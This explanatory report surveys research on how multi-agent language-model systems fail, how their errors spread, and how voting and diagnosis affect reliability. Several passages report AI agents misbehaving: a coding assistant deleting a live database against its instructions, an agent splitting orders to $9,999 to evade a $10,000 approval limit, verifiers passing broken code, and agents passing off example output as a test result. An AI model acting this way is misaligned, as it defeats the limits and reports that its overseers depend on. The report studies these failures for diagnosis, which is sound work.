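# Reliability and failure diagnosis in multi-agent AI systems

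## What a multi-agent system is and what it means for one to fail

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each running on a large language model, that exchange information while working on a task together. Developers build these systems for jobs that are too large for a single model, such as searching through hundreds of sources. Businesses also end up with them gradually, as they add agents that have to work with one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that processes new employees and has to coordinate with the agents that set up their computer access and pay.

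### Agents, orchestrators and topologies

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software lets it act. The model picks an action, such as a web search, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, briefly defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

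Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as a set of equations. If h is the agent's history, meaning its instructions plus everything it has done and observed so far, then in simplified form

action = π(h)
observation = E(action)
new history = h + (action, observation)

where π is the decision rule that the language model supplies and E is the environment, for instance a file system or the web. The equations already show how an agent can stay wrong for a long time. A false item that enters the history remains there and bears on every later action. If the history outgrows the model's maximum input, the software cuts part of it away, and the part that goes may be true and important.

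Reid and colleagues distinguish agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the order of the model calls in advance, but they add that errors cascade through workflows too.

Kim and colleagues count a system as single-agent even when the model reviews and corrects its own work, because one loop still makes all the decisions. With two or more agents the designer has further choices to make. The topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. The orchestration policy covers how the team merges its results, what it retains between rounds and when it stops. Many teams give much of this work to an orchestrator, an agent that hands out subtasks to others and collects what they return. Kim and colleagues compare four topologies:

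| Topology | Who can send messages to whom | How the team reaches one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator; the agents have no contact with one another | The aggregator joins the reports together without comparing them |
| Centralized | An orchestrator exchanges messages with each worker; the workers have no contact with one another | The orchestrator reviews and combines the workers' results, over several rounds if necessary |
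| Decentralized | Every agent can message every other agent | The agents debate in rounds and seek a consensus |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator exchanges messages with each worker, and some workers can also message each other | The orchestrator combines results that the workers have partly discussed |

Kim and colleagues used a passive aggregator in the independent design, ruling out even a majority vote, because they wanted to see what parallel work achieves without any cross-checking.

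The number of links grows much faster among peers than under an orchestrator. Fifty workers under one orchestrator have fifty links to it, while fifty peers form 1,225 pairs. The orchestrator can stop a bad result before it reaches the other workers. But Reid and colleagues point out that if the orchestrator divides the task badly, every worker inherits the mistake, and the workers generally can't notice it because they don't see the whole task.

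Some teams fit none of the four designs neatly. Reid and colleagues also describe long-running agents that each handle one department's work and contact one another only when their work overlaps, sometimes with no advance information about which other agents exist. Most published experiments use a simpler setup in which a few agents share one task with a known correct answer.

### One task through an orchestrated team

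Anthropic's research system is a centralized team. When a user asks about the semiconductor shortage, for example, the question goes to a lead agent, which is the orchestrator. The lead agent writes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the software truncates the agent's context once it passes 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then creates several subagents and sends each a description of its subtask. Each subagent searches, reads the results, searches again and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and either creates more subagents or ends the research. A final agent matches the claims in the report to their sources, and the user receives the answer.

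A step is one turn of an agent's loop, made up of an action and its result. The subtask descriptions and the returned findings are messages. The trace is the ordered record of all inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs.

In early versions of the system, the lead agent gave subagents instructions for this kind of task that were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. This could happen without any tool breaking, and each subagent interpreted its instructions defensibly. A reader would have found the final report thin, but couldn't have told from it that the cause was an instruction sent near the start of the run.

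OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for recording such runs, has one type of entry for invoking an agent and another for executing a tool. An entry has fields for the agent's name, the model, the token count and the type of any error, but the text of the messages is optional. A trace can therefore follow the standard and show that a lead agent called three subagents, but leave out what it told them, which is the one thing an investigator would need in the chip example.

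### Reliability and robustness

A reliable team succeeds repeatedly under normal conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses "reliability" in its engineering sense, which is stricter than the everyday one. A claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated conditions of use, and evidence from those conditions. If the model, a prompt or a tool changes, the old evidence may no longer hold, and the affected parts need new tests. A team has many such parts, so the evidence for its reliability easily becomes outdated.

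An average score on a benchmark does not establish reliability in this sense. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by running an agent several times on each task, taking the share p of successful runs, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging the result over all tasks. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both average 50 per cent on a hundred tasks. An agent that solves the same fifty tasks every time scores 1, while one that has even odds on every task scores close to 0 over many runs. An employer could rely on the first agent for its fifty tasks and on the second for none. Because consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, the measure should be read together with the success rate.

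Robustness means that the system continues to work when a part is faulty, missing or hostile. Rabanser and colleagues measure the milder cases by injecting timeouts and error responses into the agent's tools. Their score is the success rate under those faults divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives 0.75. The baseline matters here too, because an agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time with or without faults scores 1.

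Researchers differ on how reliability and robustness relate. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one dimension of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety, and they leave deliberate attacks out of their tests. Separating the two terms is useful for teams of agents because a team can be reliable without being robust. For example, a team of five agents may answer correctly for months while every agent works properly, then produce nonsense when one of them returns garbage.

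A team can be unreliable even when each of its members is reliable. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong, yet no component appears to have failed when an engineer examines each one alone. *AgentSoV* (2026) also starts from the observation that capable agents do not necessarily make a reliable system.

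### Errors, failed tasks and harms

An error is something wrong inside a run, such as a false statement, a misread number or a breach of one of the system's own rules. A failed task is a run that does not achieve its objective. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines failure this way and reports failure rates between 41 and 86.7 per cent in seven open-source systems of the time. A harm is damage to people, property or data.

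Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical supply chain in which an error leads to a failure and then a financial loss. A forecasting agent makes the error by misreading "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The procurement agent accepts the forecast and calculates materials for 105,000 units, so the plan fails at its purpose of matching supply to demand. The procurement agent also places rush orders at premium prices, and the company loses money.

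However, an error does not always cause the task to fail. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) describes a small team of agents that must choose between two verdicts, BETA and DELTA, by adding up the weights of the reports it receives. Two independent reports support BETA with a weight of two each. Two reports support DELTA with a weight of three each, but both are copies of one news story, and under the rules copies count only once. BETA should therefore win by four to three. In one run, the step that admits evidence counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by six to four. The team still answered BETA because the agent that combined the reports had the rule in its own instructions and merged the copies. Han deliberately broke the evidence rules in 72 controlled runs, and in 43 of them the answer was still correct. An engineer who examines only failed runs would miss the errors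 in those 43, and the same fault could cause a wrong answer in a later run if no agent corrects it.

The BETA run is a success under Cemri and colleagues' definition of failure, but Pan and colleagues would also count an unacceptable process as a failure, including unauthorized actions and breaches of privacy, whatever the final output. The wider definition suits safety better because harm often comes from an action rather than an answer. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

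The same authors score safety as 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in one task out of a hundred still scores 0.99. The authors exclude this score from their overall reliability average because averaging would hide such rare but severe violations.

### From detection to repair

Dealing with a failure requires noticing it, finding where it began, understanding how it happened, and changing something in response. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next.

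Detection is noticing that a run went wrong. Anthropic's users did this when they complained that agents were "not finding obvious information". The engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool until they added full tracing. Software can also detect failures. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a filter that picks out abnormal runs, then passes selected evidence from them to a language model to look for the source of the failure.

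That search is called attribution, which means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. The usual target is the decisive error, which *DCFA* (2026) defines as the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. Someone repairing the system will often prefer this to a list of everything that went wrong, since many errors in a long trace make no difference to the outcome. The definition can determine which agent is blamed. In an example from Cemri and colleagues, an agent with access to a phone service did not tell its supervisor agent what format a username had to take. The supervisor did not ask and kept trying to log in, and the task failed. Correcting either agent might have saved the run, but under this definition the agent that withheld the format is to blame because its mistake came first.

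Knowing which agent made the error, and at which step, does not explain why it left the format out. The cause might be its instructions, the model, or a history that had lost the relevant line. An explanation also has to trace the error's effects on later steps, and *AgentSoV* requires a diagnosis to do this as well as find the origin. *DiLLS* (2026), which draws on interviews with developers, found that they work in a similar order. They form a general picture of the run, look for the behaviour behind the failure, and then interpret it in context, because a later action may have made up for a failed one.

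Repair is a change to the system that prevents the failure from recurring. In ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, Cemri and colleagues found that the product chief agent could end a discussion without the chief executive's consent. They gave the chief executive the last word, and task success rose by 9.4 per cent. Other fixes only test a diagnosis. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that alters an intermediate state in a failed run and checks whether the failure disappears. If it does, the diagnosis gains support, but the system itself remains unchanged for future tasks. Han notes that a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair.

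### The argument for diagnosis

In their survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe that a local error can spread from agent to agent until its origin is hard to find. They add that longer runs and closer dependence between agents make the causes harder to see, and that people cannot trace them by hand at scale. They conclude that attempts at improvement lack direction without reliable diagnosis. The broader argument for treating diagnosis as a safety matter has two parts. The first is that larger teams fail in ways that are harder to trace. The second is that if nobody can trace a failure, engineers cannot reliably fix it, nobody can claim to understand the system, and no person or company can properly answer for the failure. Neither is obvious, because several agents can also correct one another's mistakes by voting, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge,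 and Anthropic resumes many interrupted runs with automatic retries and saved checkpoints, which do not depend on knowing whose mistake it was.

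## What failures look like in execution records

Whether failures are hard to trace depends partly on what kinds occur. Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 execution traces from seven open-source frameworks and labelled the failures in each using their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failure modes.

MetaGPT and ChatDev both imitate a software company and write small programs. HyperAgent repairs bugs in existing code. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated versions of everyday services such as email and a music player. The AG2 conversations are about mathematics problems. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general assistants.

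The failure rates of 41 to 86.7 per cent come from these systems running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cemri and colleagues say the range covers seven systems in their text but six in their chart caption, and they warn against comparing the systems because the benchmarks differed. The programming tasks were deliberately easy and included games such as tic-tac-toe and sudoku, for which many solutions are available online. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates from early 2025 are weak evidence of how often current systems fail.

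### Building a list of failures from traces

Six experts read 150 traces from five of the frameworks and described what went wrong in each, without a preset list of failure types. They compared and merged their descriptions until they found no new types of failure in further traces. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on the work.

Three annotators then checked whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. They labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements, rewrote the definitions and repeated the exercise, for three rounds in all. In the final rounds they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what luck would produce:

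κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The correction for chance matters here because most failure modes are absent from most traces, and two labellers who rarely mark a mode will usually agree by chance that it is absent. If two labellers each mark a failure mode in 15 per cent of traces at random, they will agree on about 74.5 per cent of traces (0.15² + 0.85²). If they actually agree on 94 per cent, kappa is (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.76.

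Those numbers are close to the results for OpenAI's o1, the model that labelled most of the dataset. When Cemri and colleagues gave it the definitions and some labelled examples, its labels matched the experts' in 94 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.77. Without the examples, raw agreement was still 89 per cent, but kappa fell to 0.58. Even with the examples, o1 missed 23 per cent of the failures that the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it marked were ones the experts had not. People labelled only 210 of the traces, so the other 1,432 have only the model's labels.

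The figure of 0.88 is somewhat inflated, since the annotators had just settled the definitions together and the exercise covered only 15 traces. When human annotators later checked two systems that had not been used to build the list, the figure was 0.79.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee that two labels describe different problems. In one HyperAgent run, the agent that searches the code came up with a fix for a bug in a plotting library but did not pass it on to the planner. Cemri and colleagues labelled this information withholding. In another run, the same kind of agent came up with a fix for a bug in a code checker but sent the planner only the location and text of the relevant code. They labelled this a mismatch between reasoning and action. These may be the same problem, but an engineer counting labels would count them as two.

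### The fourteen failure modes

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share of labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The result breaks a stated requirement | 11.8 |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent oversteps its role or behaves like another agent | 1.5 |
| System design | Step repetition | The team redoes work that it has finished | 15.7 |
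| System design | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent exchanges and returns to an earlier state | 2.8 |
| System design | Unawareness of termination conditions | The team carries on when it should stop | 12.4 |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2 |
| Misalignment between agents | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8 |
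| Misalignment between agents | Task derailment | The team drifts to a different task | 7.4 |
| Misalignment between agents | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something that another needs | 0.85 |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards a relevant message | 1.9 |
| Misalignment between agents | Mismatch between reasoning and action | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2 |
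| Verification | Premature termination | The team stops before it has met its objective | 6.2 |
| Verification | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2 |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but reaches the wrong conclusion | 9.1 |

The percentages in the table are shares of all labels, not of runs, so they add up to 100 apart from rounding. System design accounts for about 44 per cent of labels, misalignment between agents for 32 per cent and verification for 24 per cent. One run can have several labels, so the 15.7 per cent for step repetition is not the proportion of runs that repeated steps. That proportion could be far higher in a given system. In 100 ChatDev runs on Qwen2.5-Coder, a freely downloadable coding model, the annotator found step repetition 96 times.

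Each failure type's share also depends on the mix of systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT supplied 760 of the 1,642 traces, while HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus supplied 30 each. Each run on a weak model also counts for more, because weak models collect more labels. A hundred ChatDev runs on CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023, produced 801 labels, compared with 293 for a hundred runs on Qwen2.5-Coder. The systems also failed in different ways. AppWorld often stopped too early, whereas OpenManus tended to repeat itself. A developer would therefore learn more from labelling their own system's traces than from the pooled table.

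The name of the largest category, "system design", implies that the design causes the failures. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't remove them, just as an organization of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. They support this by comparing two systems that both used GPT-4o. MetaGPT had 60 to 68 per cent fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories, though it had 1.56 times as many verification failures. But the choice of model also made a difference. MetaGPT had 39 per cent fewer "system design" failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A "system design" label therefore describes behaviour, and an engineer still has to find out whether the instructions, the workflow or the model produced it.

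### Three failed runs

The case of the phone agent and the username comes from AppWorld. Each agent in that system manages one service and has its documentation, while a supervisor holds the user's credentials. The phone agent could look up the required username format, but only the supervisor could supply the username, and neither had both pieces of information. The designers had told the service agents to ask the supervisor for clarification whenever they needed it, but the two agents never combined their information.

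Cemri and colleagues use this run to illustrate information withholding, although the supervisor's part in it also fits their definition of failing to ask for clarification. They note that missing information can look the same whether one agent didn't send it, another ignored it, or the software dropped it from the history. The repeated login errors show that something is wrong, but an investigator has to know what information each agent had at the time to tell these causes apart.

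In the second example, a user asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a new five-letter word each day, but the program it wrote chose words from a fixed list. Because the request was open to interpretation, the researchers tried a prompt that explicitly ruled out a fixed word bank. ChatDev again used a fixed list and introduced new errors, so a vague prompt is an unlikely explanation. Cemri and colleagues blame the way the system interprets specifications, and they did raise ChatDev's success rate by rewriting its roles. However, the Wordle runs alone don't rule out the simpler explanation that the model would have ignored the instruction even without other agents.

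The third is a chess program, also from ChatDev, which has separate phases for reviewing and testing code. The program compiled and passed review but was unusable. It contained bugs that appeared only when it ran, and nobody had checked it against the rules of chess. The researchers found that many verifying agents did little more than check whether code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, even when prompted to check thoroughly.

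A separate chess program from MetaGPT shows how tests can pass without checking much. The published extract of the code works out legal moves only for pawns, with a comment in place of the logic for other pieces. The tests in the extract check that pieces such as the knight and bishop can make legal moves, but none checks that the program rejects illegal ones, so a program that allowed every move would pass them all.

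### Failures that look like success

A crash is easier to notice than a wrong answer in the right format. When a program crashes, it stops, and the software usually records an error message and where the error occurred. The next agent can read a wrong answer and continue, and the run ends normally. To notice the mistake, someone has to compare the output with something outside the run, such as the rules of chess or what the user actually wanted.

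Such a silent failure can look ordinary, as in one AG2 trace. The problem listed what a customer paid for an aquarium, rocks, coral and fish food, but gave no price for the 20 fish she also bought. The agent wrote a program that set the cost of the fish at 20 dollars. The program ran without error and returned a total of 43 dollars, which the agent gave as the answer. In a HyperAgent run, an agent responsible for running tests said that its output was "just an example". The planner thanked it for running the test and treated the result as a pass. A search for error codes would miss this failure, because the only warning was in ordinary English.

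Tool calls can fail in the same way. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) describe calls that are plausible in structure but wrong in meaning in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers on failures of language-model agents. If an agent invents the name of a tool, the software can reject the call. If it calls a real tool with the wrong date or account number, the tool may well carry out the request. Albayaydh and colleagues also cite a test in which users left out information that a tool required, and the models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. A log that records only the type of any error would capture the invented tool name but miss the wrong date or account number.

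An agent's stated confidence gives little warning of a wrong answer either. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had agents debate questions and report how sure they were in each round. Average confidence in the last round was 93 per cent when the final answer was right and 89 per cent when it was wrong. Confidence also rose more during debates that ended in a wrong answer, by 10.5 points compared with 5.5.

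Agreement in the first round, before the agents had seen one another's answers, was a more useful sign. Teams that agreed immediately were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for teams that needed more rounds. But when an immediate agreement was wrong, the record contains no dispute that might draw an engineer's attention.

### Later evidence from debating agents

Pitre and colleagues built their own taxonomy from these debates. Three, five or seven agents answered a question independently, read one another's answers and explanations, and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they didn't agree by then, a moderator usually chose the answer. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics and general knowledge, and the agents also did programming tasks in similar rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of those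 that went beyond one round.

They fixed six broad categories in advance and used language models to summarize each trace and sort the failures into finer types. Human annotators who had not seen the taxonomy then described the errors in 200 failed runs, and 93.4 per cent of these errors fitted one of its detailed labels. The researchers also asked models to label whole traces directly, which is closer to how most of the MAST labels were made, and found the results unreliable, particularly for the detailed types.

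Unlike the MAST shares, their percentages refer to runs, and one run can count under several headings. In 62.1 per cent of the failed runs, agents stuck to a wrong interpretation after a correction or an alternative had appeared. In 59.6 per cent, they agreed too early, without checking the answer independently. New errors were most common in the second round, when agents first reacted to one another.

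Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 runs that had ended correctly, to see which errors distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The comparison leaves out the programming tasks, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

| Type of error | Failed runs (%) | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recover from an error | 94 | 37 |
| Faulty consensus or decision | 93 | 51 |
| Poor coordination, including by a moderator | 53 | 14 |
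| Faulty reasoning or misunderstanding of the task | 35 | 35 |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 38 | 39 |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful teams also make mistakes but differ from failed teams in recovering from them. The result in the top row is partly true by definition, however. A team counts as having failed to recover if it has an opportunity to correct an error and does not reach or keep the better-supported answer, which describes nearly every team that ends several rounds of discussion with a wrong answer. The groups were also labelled differently. The model that labelled the successful runs did not know how they had ended, whereas the prompt for the failed runs was written on the assumption that they had failed. The first method picked up minor faults that the second missed, which could also hide a real difference in reasoning errors.

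Of the 500 successful runs, 91.2 per cent contained at least one error, which agrees with Han's observation that a team can break its own rules and still answer correctly. This finding depends less on the comparison above and matters most for diagnosis, because an investigator who finds a mistake in a failed run can't assume that it caused the failure. Cemri and colleagues also found faulty verification in both successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. In their data, not knowing when to stop and withholding information occurred only in failed runs, and they call such errors more "fatal". Judging by the percentages, they examined only about 60 runs in total, so the result for withholding may depend on a single run in each system.

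Together, the two studies give some idea of which patterns recur across models. The debaters ranged from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Some of these are newer than GPT-4o, but neither study included the strongest models of 2026, so it is not known how often those would fail in the same ways.

Weak checking is prominent in both studies. Ignoring other agents' input is also prominent in the debates but makes up only 1.9 per cent of the MAST labels. This difference isn't evidence of a change over time, because the percentages count different things and a debate offers many more chances to ignore someone. Withholding information is rare in both studies, accounting for 0.85 per cent of MAST labels, while Pitre and colleagues found poor sharing of information in 29 of their 3,211 failed runs. The MAST labels for repeating steps and not knowing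 when to stop have no close counterpart in the debates, perhaps because the debates were limited to five rounds.

The newer study also found that giving agents access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Adding a supervisor reduced switching between answers but did not reduce failures overall, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. Cemri and colleagues, by contrast, improved ChatDev's results by clarifying roles and authority. The findings may differ because a clear division of roles matters more for writing software in phases than for debating a question.

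### Failures that a trace may not show

Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute in Australia, compiled a list by a different route. They asked what could go wrong when a single organization deploys several agents, drew on earlier research, and illustrated each failure mode with an invented example. Their list has six entries:

- Cascading reliability failures, in which one agent's unexpected mistake passes through the others, as with the misread sales chart.
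- Communication failures, in which agents misunderstand one another or lose information.
- Monoculture collapse, in which agents that share a model also share its blind spots.
- Conformity bias, in which agents reinforce an error by agreeing with it.
- Deficient theory of mind, in which an agent misjudges what others know or intend to do.
- Mixed motives, in which agents pursue separate goals at the organization's expense.

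Some of this overlaps with MAST. In one of the invented examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents they can use power normally, which overloads the substation. An annotator using the MAST list might label this as a failure to ask for clarification. Cemri and colleagues also use theory of mind to explain why agents leave out what others need to know. However, Reid and colleagues cite the MAST study in their account of communication failures, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

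Similar caution applies to the six clusters into which Albayaydh and colleagues grouped more than sixty published error categories. They took reassurance from how closely MAST's three categories map onto two of the clusters, but they had derived the clusters partly from MAST, so some resemblance was inevitable. Only two of the 27 papers they drew on were mainly about coordination between agents.

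Conformity bias has better support. MAST has no label for it, but Reid and colleagues described it in July 2025, and Pitre and colleagues found very similar behaviour, early agreement, in most failed debates. Repetition and not knowing when to stop make up 28 per cent of MAST labels, but the Gradient Institute's list mentions them only briefly, as conversational loops. People who imagine how a system might fail seem to overlook the tedious failures that are common in real traces.

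Monoculture collapse and mixed motives are the entries furthest from MAST, and an annotator who reads one trace at a time would have trouble seeing either. Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one model, that miss the same new type of fraud. The trace would show all five agreeing that a transaction was legitimate, just as it would if they were right. Someone could detect the problem only by comparing many such decisions with known fraud cases.

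In the example of mixed motives, one agent must keep products in stock and another must limit the money tied up in stock. The second agent requires approval for any order above $10,000, so the first starts splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Each agent meets its own target, but the company loses its bulk discounts. The benchmark tasks behind MAST could hardly have produced this conflict, because they give a team one shared objective and each run ends when the task does. If such agents ran in a company for months, the trace of any single order would show a valid purchase below the approval limit.

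## How one agent's error spreads and what stops it

The simplest model of a team is a chain, in which each agent completes one step and passes its result to the next. The task succeeds only if every step does. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and a failure at one step doesn't change the odds at another, the probabilities multiply:

P(task succeeds) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If a task takes ten steps and the agent at each step is right 95 per cent of the time, the team succeeds about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99 per cent per step, the chance of completing a hundred steps is 36.6 per cent, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the agent-software vendor Lyzr.

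Suppose that a checker examines every step and corrects 80 per cent of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the chance of completing ten steps rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. This assumes that the checker never damages correct work. If it also spoils 1 per cent of correct results, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.9805, and all ten succeed only 82 per cent of the time. Even rare false alarms reduce reliability noticeably, because most of the results a checker sees are correct.

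The chain formula underestimates reliability when later agents repair earlier mistakes. Pitre and colleagues found errors in many successful debates, so later agents evidently repaired those errors. *MASIF* (2026) also describes how teams absorb some errors and spread others.

The formula is too optimistic if p comes from testing each agent alone, because handing work over also creates errors. *AgentAsk* (2025), an audit of the messages between agents in 824 execution logs, traces most errors to agents that got their own part wrong or handed over unclear or incomplete information. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes an error as gaining authority each time an agent relays it. If so, a checker late in the chain would be less likely to question the error than one near the start.

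### When each agent rewrites the answer

Some chains remove errors as they get longer. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported) through chains of two or three language models. They ran 500 chains on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Software split every answer into single claims, compared each claim with reference facts and had a language model judge it. This produced a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

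In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The researchers matched claims between consecutive answers and found that the next agent corrected 35.2 per cent of them and weakened 19.4 per cent. It preserved a hallucination in 21.3 per cent of cases and made one worse in 7.3 per cent. The agents also deleted 11.4 per cent of claims and "overcorrected" 3.8 per cent, distorting or removing something true. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

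Each agent in these chains received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote the whole answer again instead of adding a new part, as agents do in the formula's chain. A later agent could therefore drop a false claim without losing anything it needed.

However, the size of the improvement is doubtful. The three models' average scores match the averages for the three positions in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The last answer may have scored better partly because a different model wrote it.

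The paper also compares all six orders of the models, which helps to separate the two effects. GPT-5.3 scored 0.422 when it went first, but 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders that put it last. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271. Roughly 0.09 of the original fall of 0.15 therefore seems to come from seeing earlier answers, and the rest from the choice of final model. The loss of accuracy also depends on the final model, since chains ending with GPT-5.3 had an accuracy of about 0.79, the same as GPT-5.3's answers when it went first.

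Jamshidi and colleagues describe further tests with deliberately inserted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but give no results for them, so it is unclear whether the improvement would continue in longer chains. Rewriting is also a poor substitute for looking things up, since a single model with access to retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain.

### Voting and common-cause failure

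Another way to stop an error is to give several agents the same task and take a majority vote. If three independent agents are each right 90 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97.2 per cent of the time.

Patel and colleagues calculate that five agents, each with a 5 per cent error rate, would together be wrong in about 0.1 per cent of cases, and they report 3.4 failures per million when the system can call on up to 13 agents. They assume that errors are independent because each model call uses a different random seed and sampling settings. But a different seed does not give a model knowledge it lacks, and copies of one model that misread an ambiguous sentence will often misread it in the same way.

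Engineers call this common-cause failure, when several components fail together for a shared reason. The monoculture collapse that Reid and colleagues describe is an example. Using different models helps, though agents built on different models may still share a prompt, a source of evidence and much of their training data. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, represent such overlap with a method from industrial safety called the beta factor. If three equally good agents each fail with probability θ, and a fraction γ of those failures has a cause that affects all three at once, then

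c = γθ
q = (θ − c) / (1 − c)
P(vote fails) = c + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³)

Here c is the probability of the shared failure, and q is the probability that an agent fails for its own reasons when the shared failure has not occurred. The expression in the last brackets is the probability that at least two of the three agents fail separately. For agents that are right 90 per cent of the time, θ is 0.1 and the results are:

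| Share of failures with a common cause (γ) | Success rate of the vote (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2 |
| 0.2 | 96.1 |
| 0.5 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 90.0 |

Adding more agents reduces only the risk from separate failures. When half of the failures have a common cause, the probability of a common-cause failure, c, is 0.05, so no number of voters can raise the success rate above 95 per cent. Even a small share of common-cause failures can make a very ambitious target unattainable. If only 1 per cent of the failures in the Lyzr example had a common cause, the vote would fail at least 500 times per million, compared with the claimed 3.4.

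Where the vote happens in the workflow also matters. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that a vote among copies of the last agent cannot remove an error that every copy receives from the same earlier agent. For example, three procurement agents reading the same mistaken forecast of 105,000 units would all order too much.

### A range of reliability instead of one figure

These calculations start from an exact success rate, but developers have to estimate it from a limited number of tests. An agent that passes 20 out of 20 tests may still fail sometimes. Statisticians usually handle this by combining the test results with a prior, an assumption about the failure rate made before any tests. With few tests, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

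Imprecise probability avoids choosing one. The analyst takes a whole set of reasonable priors, calculates the failure rate under each, and reports the lowest and highest results. In a simple version, if an agent fails f times in n tests and the priors together carry the weight of s imaginary tests, the range is

from f / (n + s) to (f + s) / (n + s)

With s = 2, an agent that never fails in 20 tests has an estimated failure rate between 0 and 9.1 per cent. If it never fails in 200 tests, the upper limit drops to about 1 per cent. A wider range means that more of the estimate depends on assumptions.

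Tunctürk and colleagues use a more elaborate set of priors to estimate each agent's range, then use those ranges to estimate one for the whole team. Their calculation also accounts for the mix of easy and hard requests the system will receive and the chance that the voting software fails. They tested the method on agents that read chemical hazard statements from saved pages of a European Union register. Three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B, read the pages for nine substances ten times each.

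GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. On the seven substances with more than one hazard statement, Gemini failed in 7 of 69 runs and Qwen in 30 of 70. The estimated ranges were:

| System | Estimated failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05–3.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2–12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9–37.7 |
| Majority vote of the three | 3.6–6.2 |

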